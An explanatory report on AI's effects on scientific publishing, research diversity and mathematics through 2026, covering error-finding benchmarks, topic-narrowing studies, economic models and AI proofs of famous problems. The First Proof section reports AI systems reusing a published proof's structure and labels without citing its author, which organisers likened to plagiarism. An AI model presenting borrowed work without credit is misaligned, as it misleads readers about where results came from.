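At least one conference is becoming less strict. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency banned AI-generated text for its 2026 meeting. For 2027 it will allow such text if authors disclose substantial use and take full responsibility, as Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*. A disclosure rule is more practical than an unenforceable ban, but it doesn't reduce the number of papers.

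Funders and preprint servers began limiting submissions in 2025. The US National Institutes of Health capped applications at six per lead researcher per year, after one researcher submitted more than 40 in a single round. In computer science, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. Both measures target documents that AI can write without new experiments.

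### AI as reviewer and error-finder

The slowdown scenario assumes that checking papers will still take a lot of work. If AI makes checking as easy as writing, more papers need not mean more errors. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, expects AI to make reviewing faster and better. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* compares AI-produced research to mass-produced clothes, which can be perfectly good, but acknowledges that scientists will struggle to tell good analyses from bad ones.

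In 2025, *CycleResearcher* reported that an AI reviewer predicted papers' scores with 27% less error than individual human reviewers. This is less impressive than it sounds, because human reviewers often disagree and a reviewer who gives every paper a score near the average will rarely be far off. Predicting reviewers' scores also doesn't establish whether a paper is right.

Tests of error-finding are more informative, and they show rapid improvement. In May 2025, Guijin Son and colleagues gave AI models 83 papers with known serious errors. The best model found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of its reports were correct. In December 2025, Federico Bianchi and colleagues used a newer model to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in published AI papers. Human experts checked 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. The second test included many smaller mistakes,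 so the 6% and 83% aren't strictly comparable. But the newer model's reports are accurate enough to be worth an author's time, which the earlier model's were not.

AI has also become good at rerunning other people's analyses. CORE-Bench, which Kapoor, Narayanan and others published in 2024, tests whether an AI agent can use a paper's code and data to reproduce its results. The best agent at first completed 21% of the hardest tasks. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 95%, after the researchers corrected mistakes in the grading. This removes a tedious part of checking, but it would not expose data leakage. If a researcher puts the same patients in the training and test data, rerunning the code gives the same inflated score. To catch the error, the agent would also have to check whether the data were split properly.

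Such tools may be best used before submission, when an error affects only the author. The 2026 STOC conference offered authors free feedback from a version of Google's Gemini model adapted to check mathematical proofs. Woodruff explains in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that the feedback was optional and went only to the authors, so they could fix mistakes without reviewers learning of them.

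The proof-checking program Lean can check every step of a mathematical proof, so a flood of mathematics papers no longer has to bring many false theorems. Most other sciences have no similar way to check a paper's claims.

Even if papers could be checked perfectly, reviewers would still have much of their work to do. ICLR distinguishes between judging whether a paper's claims are correct and judging whether they matter. AI can take over more and more of the checking for correctness, which is mostly objective, but whether claims matter depends on what a community of researchers wants to understand. If all 1,665 submissions to STOC were correct, the committee would still have to choose which ones attendees should spend the week hearing about.

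## Whether AI narrows what scientists study

If AI draws scientists towards the same few questions, progress could slow even when every paper is correct and reviewers have time to read them all. A conference committee can choose only among the papers that scientists write, so it can't select work on questions that nobody studied.

AI learns patterns from data, so it helps most where data are plentiful. Suppose a field has 100 laboratories spread evenly over 20 questions, and each publishes one paper a year. Four of the questions have large public datasets, and AI lets each laboratory working on them publish three papers a year. The other 80 laboratories can triple their output by switching to those questions. If half of them do, the field publishes 220 papers a year instead of 100, but 60 laboratories work on the four data-rich questions and only 40 on the other sixteen.

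Economists call the tendency to study questions with plenty of data the streetlight effect, after the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Switching to these questions makes sense for each laboratory, and some of the extra papers will be valuable. But questions with little data, such as how life began, get less attention, however important they are.

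### Forty-one million papers

The best-known evidence comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They analysed 41,298,433 papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. They left out computer science and mathematics, where most new AI methods come from, to study what happens when other fields adopt AI.

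The team trained BERT, an early language model, to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. They first trained it on papers from eight AI journals and conferences, mixed with a random sample of other papers. They then used the model to find more AI journals and conferences, and trained it again on papers from those. Twelve experts labelled samples by hand, with three experts checking each paper. Measured against their labels, the model scored 0.875, where 1 would mean it found every AI paper and mislabelled no others.

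The study identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Many used older techniques, such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that recognise images, so the study mostly covers how scientists used AI before chatbots.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 for those who did not. But papers that used AI had smaller teams, with an average of 1.99 junior members, compared with 2.89 for other papers. AI may help the junior scientists who use it while leaving fewer places for others.

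To measure the range of topics, the team used another AI model to turn each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers. These work like coordinates on a map, so papers on similar topics lie close together. The team drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random from each field, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers, and it was shorter in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

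The team looked for a reason and found that researchers used more AI on topics with more available data, as the streetlight effect predicts. How popular a topic was, how often scientists had cited earlier work on it and how much funding it received had almost no relation to AI use.

Scientists who built on AI papers also engaged less with one another's work. Among papers that cited the same earlier paper, the share of pairs in which one cited the other was 22% lower when the earlier paper used AI. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", meaning that many people work on a popular topic but take little notice of one another. Yet the papers that cited a given AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those that cited a non-AI paper. The narrowing therefore seems to come from the choice of topics for AI projects rather than from the later work that builds on them.

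### Association and cause

The study compares AI papers with other papers, rather than science before and after AI. Papers that use any single method, such as electron microscopy, would probably cover a narrower range of topics than papers that use all other methods combined. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, so the rest could still cover the same range as before. The 4.63% is a difference in distance, not the share of topics that scientists have abandoned. It depends on the most outlying paper in each sample, but AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure, which tracks how evenly papers are spread over topics.

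The career analysis has a different problem. It counts anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI user, and people who publish a lot have more chances to do so. If AI papers were distributed at random, someone with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of having at least one, and someone with three papers a 2% chance. Productive scientists would then be more likely to count as AI users even if AI had not helped them. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. Ambition or a well-equipped laboratory could lead someone both to adopt AI and to publish more.

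### Two kinds of novelty

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, June 2026) seems to find the opposite. It compared 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that did not, all published between 2004 and 2024. The AI papers were more novel in two senses.

A paper has recombinant novelty if it cites journals that other papers rarely cite together. AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth of their field on this measure. A paper has object novelty if it introduces a new phrase that at least one later paper reuses. AI papers were 5.0 points more likely to do this, but that lead depends on statistical adjustments for things like field, year and the number of phrases in the abstract. Without them, AI papers were slightly less likely than others to introduce a new phrase.

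The results also depend on what researchers do with AI. A biologist might run a ready-made image-recognition program on photographs of cells, or rebuild it to follow cells as they divide. Ding and colleagues call the first "Tool" research and the second "Adaptation". They put papers that develop new AI methods in a third group.

| Use of AI | Lead in recombinant novelty | Lead in object novelty |
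|---|---|---|
| Applying existing AI | 19.1 points | 2.3 points |
| Adapting AI to a problem | 12.0 points | 10.2 points |
| Developing new AI methods | 10.3 points | 7.3 points |

Ding and colleagues admit that much of the 19.1 points may be automatic. A biologist who uses a ready-made program has to cite both computer vision and cell biology, an unusual mix whether or not the paper contains a new idea. Adapting the program is more likely to produce something that needs a name, so the 10.2 points are better evidence that AI can help scientists form new concepts. But scientists who adapt programs may have been more inventive to begin with.

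### Topics, citations and retractions across all fields

Castro-Torres and colleagues' survey of AI use helps to explain the recombinant result, because it suggests that AI has connected many sciences to computer science but not much to one another. Almost 75% of works that used AI cited computer science, compared with less than 30% of other works. But in most fields, works that used AI were no more likely than others to cite anything else from outside their own field.

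The survey's findings on topics match those of Hao and colleagues. In most fields, the share of works on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among works that used AI. Between a third and a half of AI works also reported using linear models, a family of standard statistical methods, so AI often supplemented familiar analysis instead of replacing it.

A narrower focus can help because, as Hao and colleagues point out, when many people study the same problem, they can repeat one another's work and reach solid answers sooner. There is little sign of this in the retraction figures. In dentistry, journals retracted 0.92 per 1,000 works that used AI and 0.44 per 1,000 that used other methods, and most health and social science fields had larger gaps. But in the physical sciences and engineering, AI works had the highest retraction rate in only four of 17 fields. Researchers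 there often build AI as well as use it, so they may know its pitfalls better. Crowded topics may also attract more people who look for errors, in which case some of the extra retractions would be a good sign.

### Why the studies can all be right

If 500 biologists all applied the same image-recognition program to the same public collection of cell photographs, they could produce 500 papers on one small topic. Each paper could still score high on recombinant novelty because it cited an unusual mix of journals.

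| Study | Measure | Result for AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Distance from the centre of a group of papers to the farthest one | 4.63% shorter |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | Share of works on the five commonest topics | About 20 points higher |
| Ding and colleagues | Chance of citing a very unusual mix of journals | 16.1 points higher |
| Ding and colleagues | Chance of introducing a phrase that others reuse | 5.0 points higher |

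The first two rows describe groups of papers and the last two describe individual papers, so the two pairs do not conflict. Together they suggest that scientists have used AI to do unusual things in a limited number of research areas. None of the three studies measured whether papers that adapt AI are as tightly clustered as papers that merely apply it.

### Chatbots and AlphaFold

Most of this research used AI to analyse data. Language models could also narrow science by making it easier to copy whatever gets published. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, by a former co-author of one of the *Nature* paper's authors, compares successful kinds of paper to genres in pop music. In political science, for example, many researchers write survey experiments because they offer a fairly reliable route through peer review. Language models are very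 good at reproducing a genre, so they could add to the already large number of papers without adding new questions.

There is little sign so far that AI has narrowed the topics scientists choose. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how much papers differ in their terminology. This diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics after 2022. In computer science it fell at a nearly constant rate, as researchers converged on subjects such as deep learning. In the health and life sciences it fell faster after 2022, but most of that decline disappeared when the comparison excluded 105 stock phrases, so papers in these fields had become more alike mainly in their phrasing and much less in their topics.

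*Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) looked at the range of topics within individual papers. After 2022, this range changed no more in subfields that had already used a lot of AI than in other subfields. Neither study provides much evidence about the AI agents of late 2026, because papers describe projects that began months or years earlier.

AlphaFold's predictions are the clearest case of AI broadening research. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins without a known structure to proteins whose structure biologists already knew, for which a prediction added little. Basic research on the first group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the second, as biologists moved towards proteins they had neglected. Early drug development had not yet shifted towards them.

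Hill and Stein also found that the overall rate at which biologists determined structures by experiment hardly changed. This makes it more likely that the 40% higher output the Innovation Growth Lab reported among AlphaFold users is partly due to who chose to use the tool.

AlphaFold fits the streetlight effect better than it first appears to. Scientists still studied what they had data on, but AlphaFold had produced data in areas that had none. AI that only analyses existing datasets should pull research towards them, while AI that makes new kinds of data easy to produce could spread research out.

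### Gans's model: filling gaps on a line

These studies describe AI up to about 2025. To work out what better AI might do, economists have built models of how researchers choose their questions. In *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (2025), Joshua Gans extends a model by Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider in which every question is a point on a line.

Nearby doses of a drug usually have similar effects, so testing one dose gives some information about doses close to it. If researchers have tested 10 mg and 50 mg, they can make a reasonable guess about 15 mg. They are less sure about 30 mg, which is farther from either tested dose, and even less sure about 100 mg, which is above both. A doctor acts on this knowledge only when the uncertainty is low enough. A scientist's reward is the value of a discovery to people like the doctor, minus the cost of the research, which rises with uncertainty.

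A discovery just beyond the last known point adds little. One very far beyond it leaves a gap in which doctors still have to guess. If the scientist goes a distance d beyond the last known point, the discovery is worth

d − d²/(6q)

where q is the amount of uncertainty that doctors will accept. With q = 1, this is greatest at d = 3, where it equals 1.5. A scientist whose research costs almost nothing would therefore go a distance of about 3. Higher costs shorten the step, but never to less than 2.

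Gans then gives the doctor an AI tool that perfectly answers every question between two known points, as long as the points are no farther apart than the tool's range. It cannot answer anything beyond the last known point. The doctor no longer has to guess within the tool's range, so a discovery at a distance d within that range is worth the full d. The scientist can make the most of the tool by going exactly as far as its range, or ignore it and go a distance of 3 as before.

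| AI's range | Value of going as far as the range | Value of going 3 without AI | Scientist goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |

AI with a range below 1.5 changes nothing. Above 1.5, the scientist takes smaller steps than without AI in order to get perfect answers, which Gans calls "working to the AI". The steps grow as the range increases, and beyond a range of 3 they are larger than they were without AI. The stage of smaller steps occurs only if research is cheap enough. If research is very expensive, scientists ignore AI until it can take them farther than they would have gone alone.

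AI also makes filling gaps more worthwhile. If the tool has a range of 25 mg, it cannot cover the 40 mg gap between 10 and 50 mg. A single test at 30 mg splits this into two gaps of 20 mg, and researchers can then use the tool to answer every question from 10 to 50 mg.

Smaller steps are not necessarily bad, because doctors get perfect answers in exchange. But scientists in the model consider only the immediate reward, while society also benefits from the later research that a bold discovery makes possible. A far-sighted funder would therefore keep favoring bolder projects after scientists had already begun choosing projects to suit the AI.

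The model's weakest assumption is that AI can only fill gaps. This view was common in early 2025 but is hard to apply to AI that has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. The model still suits AI tools that become unreliable outside their training data, as many in chemistry and biology do.

### The distant-ideas model: rivals with the same AI

Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, predict almost the opposite. In their model, companies innovate by combining two existing ideas. Ideas from distant fields are harder to combine, but a success adds more to knowledge and earns more. The successful company then has a monopoly until a rival's innovation displaces it.

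In the model, AI does a growing share of research tasks, which makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones. This encourages companies to be bolder. But their rivals have AI too, and cheaper research attracts more of them, so monopolies don't last as long. A bold discovery also opens up more opportunities for the rivals who will displace the discoverer. At some point the threat from rivals can outweigh the help from AI, and companies return to safer combinations. If bold discoveries gave rivals no more opportunities than safe ones, the model predicts that more AI would never make companies less bold.

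In the main simulation, boldness peaks when AI does about 80% of research tasks. In another, where bold discoveries help rivals more and new companies can enter more easily, boldness peaks at about 25%. Knowledge growth keeps speeding up past that point because discoveries come more often, but it slows beyond about 70%. Bazzichi and colleagues chose the simulations' input values to show what can happen, so the peaks are not forecasts.

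They also find that companies are too cautious from society's point of view whenever one discovery adds less than about 172% to existing knowledge, which is true of practically every real discovery. The model applies most directly to industry, since university scientists do not get a monopoly. But university scientists compete for credit, so they may also avoid a long project if rivals with AI could overtake them.

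### Data that could separate the two models

Gans expects boldness to stay level, drop and then rise as AI improves. Bazzichi and colleagues expect it to rise and then, under some conditions, fall. But Gans models improvement as an increase in the distance AI can bridge, while Bazzichi and colleagues model it as an increase in the share of tasks AI does. They could both be right about different fields, or about the same field at different times.

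The studies of published papers cannot show which of the two models is right, because they compare papers that used AI with papers that did not. Both models describe what happens as AI improves, so a test would have to follow one field through several generations of AI. Bazzichi and colleagues suggest using patent citations or the similarity of scientific texts to measure the distance between ideas.

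If Gans is right, new results should cluster near the limit of what AI can fill in. In drug research, for example, most gaps between tested doses should be just below the largest gap that the best available model can fill, and they should widen soon after a better model comes out. The distant-ideas model predicts no such clustering. It predicts that companies with the same AI will retreat to safe projects sooner in industries where patents offer little protection, because rivals catch up faster there.

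## What AI did to mathematics in 2026

Economic models of how better AI changes research are hard to test without following one field through several generations of AI. Mathematics came close to such a test in 2026. Between May and December, AI settled problems that had been open for decades, including two of the most famous in the subject. This is the nearest thing so far to a capability jump, a rise in what AI can do that is large and fast compared with the time institutions need to adapt. These results all came within seven months, whereas a doctorate takes about five years.

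If such a jump ends human research, it will probably do so first in mathematics. By December, human research there had changed but not stopped, and nobody yet had the figures to tell whether it had slowed.

### May to August

In a square grid of 100 points with neighbours one unit apart, 180 pairs of points are exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many such pairs n points can have. He knew that other arrangements do slightly better than this grid, and conjectured that none does much better as n grows. On 20 May OpenAI announced that AI had disproved the conjecture. Aaronson credits GPT-5.5 Pro in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), the disproof turned up while staff were evaluating an unreleased model.

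The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point to a new place using only addition and multiplication. It held that if one can undo such a map near every point, one can undo it everywhere, so no two points land on the same spot. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, who later announced the Riemann proof, posted a tweet-length counterexample with three variables that Claude Fable 5 had found. It also disproves the conjecture for more than three variables, because one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged, but it doesn't settle the two-variable case.

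*The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) notes that it is easy to check the counterexample by hand but much harder to see where it came from. Dozens of follow-up papers appeared within a week, many written with AI.

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, each of which solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. The fields included high-dimensional geometry, group theory and coding theory, which studies how to send messages reliably over noisy channels.

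### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether their solutions can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite. On 8 September OpenAI announced that AI agents had found one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged almost five million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to formalise the proof in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. The result has no immediate practical use, because the equations treat fluids as perfectly smooth, while real fluids consist of molecules.

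The agents used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had spent years developing. They built singularities out of infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow. An outside force drives the fluid, as a propeller would. The force for each layer was smooth, but the sum of the forces was rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth force. The remaining step was to remove the roughness. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

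Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been working on the same step for related equations, using AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. They made slow progress for most of a year. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They wanted to turn it into a readable paper before releasing it, but word of their progress reached OpenAI, and the pair released their results on the night of 7 September. Buckmaster apologised that one of the three papers was "AI slop".

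Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after hearing about the pair's work and then used the same method. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced OpenAI or that the company had used their prompts or proofs. Bubeck said that OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem by entirely different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs.

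The two sides agree on part of the history. OpenAI acknowledges that rumours about Buckmaster and Alpöge inspired its attempt, and it does not dispute their priority for the Euler result. The similarity between the proofs does little to resolve the remaining dispute, because both teams relied on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. Outsiders would probably need OpenAI's records to resolve it.

Whoever is right, the episode resembles what the distant-ideas model predicts when rivals have the same AI. A company with far more computing power overtook a year-long project within days of hearing about it, and the two mathematicians published worse papers than they had planned. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises a warning that Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), posted on 3 September. Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics,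 imagined a company solving this problem with enormous computing power while keeping the process private. Mathematics would then gain almost nothing from the solution. The actual outcome was better than that because OpenAI published a proof.

### Hundreds of results in one day

On 6 October OpenAI released the 722 papers mentioned earlier, which cover 372 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Solving an open problem therefore no longer required thousands of agents.

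The release also gave some idea of how often the model failed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, which is at most a few months of a mathematician's salary.

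*OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a paper on colouring every point of a flat surface so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The paper concludes that five colours are not enough. Mathematicians already knew that seven are enough, so the minimum would be six or seven. Other papers on the list cover faster ways to multiply large tables of numbers and the limits of approximate solutions to hard computing problems.

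OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could have flaws. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. People chose the mathematical problems, but OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders cannot check how much guidance the model had on the rest.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem

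The Riemann hypothesis concerns how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. For primes below a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number, which is 1,000 in this case.

Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true" (Yates, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026), and the proof confirmed all of them at once. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

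When a globe spins, its axis stays where it is. The plane through the equator also stays in place as a whole, although the points in it move. Mathematicians call such a line or plane an invariant subspace. A bounded linear operator is a transformation, such as a rotation, that keeps straight lines straight, leaves the centre fixed and never stretches anything by more than a fixed factor. The invariant subspace problem is whether every such operator on Hilbert space, a version of ordinary space with infinitely many dimensions, has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point at its centre. Mathematicians had asked this for decades.

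On 2 December Anthropic posted a paper, signed by Claude, that gives a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Anthropic's paper is five pages long, so AI proofs of famous problems need not run to millions of lines.

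### Elliptic curves and a technique from 2006

AI was less independent in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The line that just touches the curve at that point crosses it again at another solution in fractions, x = 1.29, y = 0.383. One can find every solution in fractions from the first by drawing more lines through known solutions and flipping the sign of y, so this curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting solutions.

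Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. AI helped people get more out of an old human idea but did not replace it. The searches also did not settle the deeper question of whether ranks have any limit.

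### First Proof

Companies choose which successes to announce and often leave out the failures, the cost and the human help. Tao (2026, in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*) makes this complaint in an essay based on a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. First Proof, an independent project run by four mathematicians, avoids much of the problem by choosing the questions in advance and publishing all the results.

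*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' own research. Each problem had a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. The organisers ran the systems themselves between 28 May and 1 June. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems and one attempt at each, without human help. Thirty experts marked the answers without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each answer. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. *Nature* described the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

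One of the four systems was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and organise its work.

| System | Main model | Total cost | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | $117 | $8–16 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1,014 | $61–198 |
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | $3,186 | $36–951 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | $4,799 | $189–757 |

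Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. Two more received an answer that experts thought might work after substantial repairs. No system made much progress on the last, a geometry problem that had taken Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best single system gave passing answers to six or seven problems.

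The passing answers varied widely in originality. One problem concerned a heat equation with random disturbances, and its three contributors had needed four to five weeks to solve it. One system impressed the referees with a correct proof that took a different route. Another problem was a variation on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had published in 2025, after working on it on and off for about four years. Three systems solved the variation by adapting Schwartz's proof. Two of them did not cite him, although they reused the labels from his paper. The organisers remark that they would have flagged such a paper for plagiarism if a person had written it. Referees also found that the systems often proved routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest ones.

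In some ways the test was harder than everyday research. The organisers had tried the problems on several models beforehand, and none of those models had solved any of the ten they kept. But a person had already found a short proof for every problem, which is not true of open problems. Weinreich objects that AI companies gave money to First Proof and some of it went to the referees as research funding. However, the referees did not know which system had written which answer, so they could hardly have favoured a donor.

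A third batch followed in October, with solutions of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Each result was two problems better than in June, at a lower cost. Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. For the same reason, the two extra problems may not reflect improvement. Citations remained weak, and referees found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers.

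The October scoring penalised wrong answers so that systems would not waste experts' time with bad proofs. Anthropic's system Siege solved three problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege declined to answer five others. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 as Siege's base model. A system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, solved no problems, at a cost of about $2,000. Mathematicians who can't pay for the leading companies' models may therefore be at a serious disadvantage.

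Open problems are much harder for AI than problems with short known proofs, and models still fail on most hard ones. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 of Erdős's unsolved problems for their interest and difficulty. They gave each of five models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. GPT-6 Astra also settled a third, but that attempt cost $405 because the model's prices were higher than the testers had assumed, so *FrontierMath Erdős* leaves it out of the score.

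### Anger, alarm and faster work

In a September 2025 post, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described AI as a good way to get unstuck but did not trust it to write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). A year later, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he no longer expected ever to "prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it" (*Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

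Two days after the announcement, the mathematician Ken Ono spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley. He told them that they might graduate into a profession that no longer existed and that they needed to brace themselves. They were angry and frustrated, and interrupted every slide with questions. One listener asked what they were supposed to take away from the talk.

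According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Ono had taken leave from an endowed chair at the University of Virginia to become the founding mathematician of Axiom Math. People who work for AI companies have an interest in making AI sound powerful, but others with less to gain were also worried. Jacob Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because there was no way to guarantee them a research career. He won a Fields Medal in July and then took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

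Young mathematicians have particular reason to worry. In *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, Howlett (2026) writes that a few months earlier any one of the summer's big results would have won its discoverer a tenure-track job. Even established mathematicians struggled to keep up with the news. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) describes repeatedly putting off a blog post on the subject because another breakthrough arrived before it was ready.

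Some mathematicians report that AI helps them work faster. Buckmaster and Alpöge's progress in August is one example. Even Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, accepts that it has sped up mathematicians' work over the past two years. Weinreich describes a test in which Ronnie Cheng finished a combinatorics paper and, before releasing it, gave the problem to an AI system called Danus. Danus produced an equivalent proof and wrote its own paper. These are individual cases, and no survey has measured how much time AI saves mathematicians on average.

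Weinreich objects that solving problems matters more to mathematicians than having the solutions, much as an athlete's job is to play well, not only to win. A paper used to show that its author had worked through a piece of mathematics and understood it, but a paper written by AI doesn't show this. Weinreich wants departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and to give more credit for papers written without it. Such rules could keep people doing mathematics without slowing progress, because companies could go on proving theorems much faster. But the rules would be hard to enforce, because a committee cannot easily tell whether someone got an idea from a chatbot.

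More than 100 mathematicians founded the Association for Human Mathematics on 9 September, and it had about 700 members by the end of the month. A statement by Fields Medallists describing a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians gathered 8,000 signatures. Nine leading mathematicians also formed an advisory group on AI, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the company drew on the group's advice for the October release.

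*Knowledge Collapse*, an essay in Boston Review, describes the vast majority of mathematicians as carrying on with their usual routine and enjoying it.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians began preparing a common response a year before the Navier–Stokes proof. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists and other scholars met in Leiden in September 2025, and a smaller group spent the next eight months drafting recommendations. They published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed.

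According to the declaration, mathematicians should disclose the AI tools they use, take full responsibility for correctness and try to credit the earlier work that AI drew on, and only people should be credited as authors. The declaration recommends that mathematical organisations insist on peer-reviewed publication and, where appropriate, on formal proofs or a human explanation of the main arguments, and that they support research laboratories independent of industry. It also recommends that governments regulate AI companies and pay for public computing facilities, and that these companies and the mathematicians who work with them meet the same standards as everyone else.

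Tao considers the declaration an excellent starting point, while Weinreich thinks it leaves signatories too much room for interpretation. The declaration is voluntary, and companies have not followed all of it. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in a press release before peer review. Anthropic's December paper carries Claude's name, although the declaration reserves credit for people.

The declaration took eight months, which is fast for an international body of scholars, but it describes AI as it was in May 2026. Within four months of its publication, AI had solved one of the Clay Institute's prize problems.

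### Submissions, jobs and students

The best figures on submissions come from theoretical computer science, where the number of papers sent to the STOC conference doubled. No one has published a comparable count for mathematics journals, so we don't know whether their submissions have risen as much.

No published figures yet show whether mathematics departments are hiring fewer people because of AI. The first hiring season since the Navier–Stokes proof is still under way, and a department that cuts a post may have several reasons. *Knowledge Collapse* reports that the United States lost 200 mathematics PhD places in one year, but attributes the loss to cuts in graduate programmes, not AI. Students who began a doctorate in autumn 2026 had applied before most of the year's results came out, so the first enrolment figures that could reflect those results will come in 2027.

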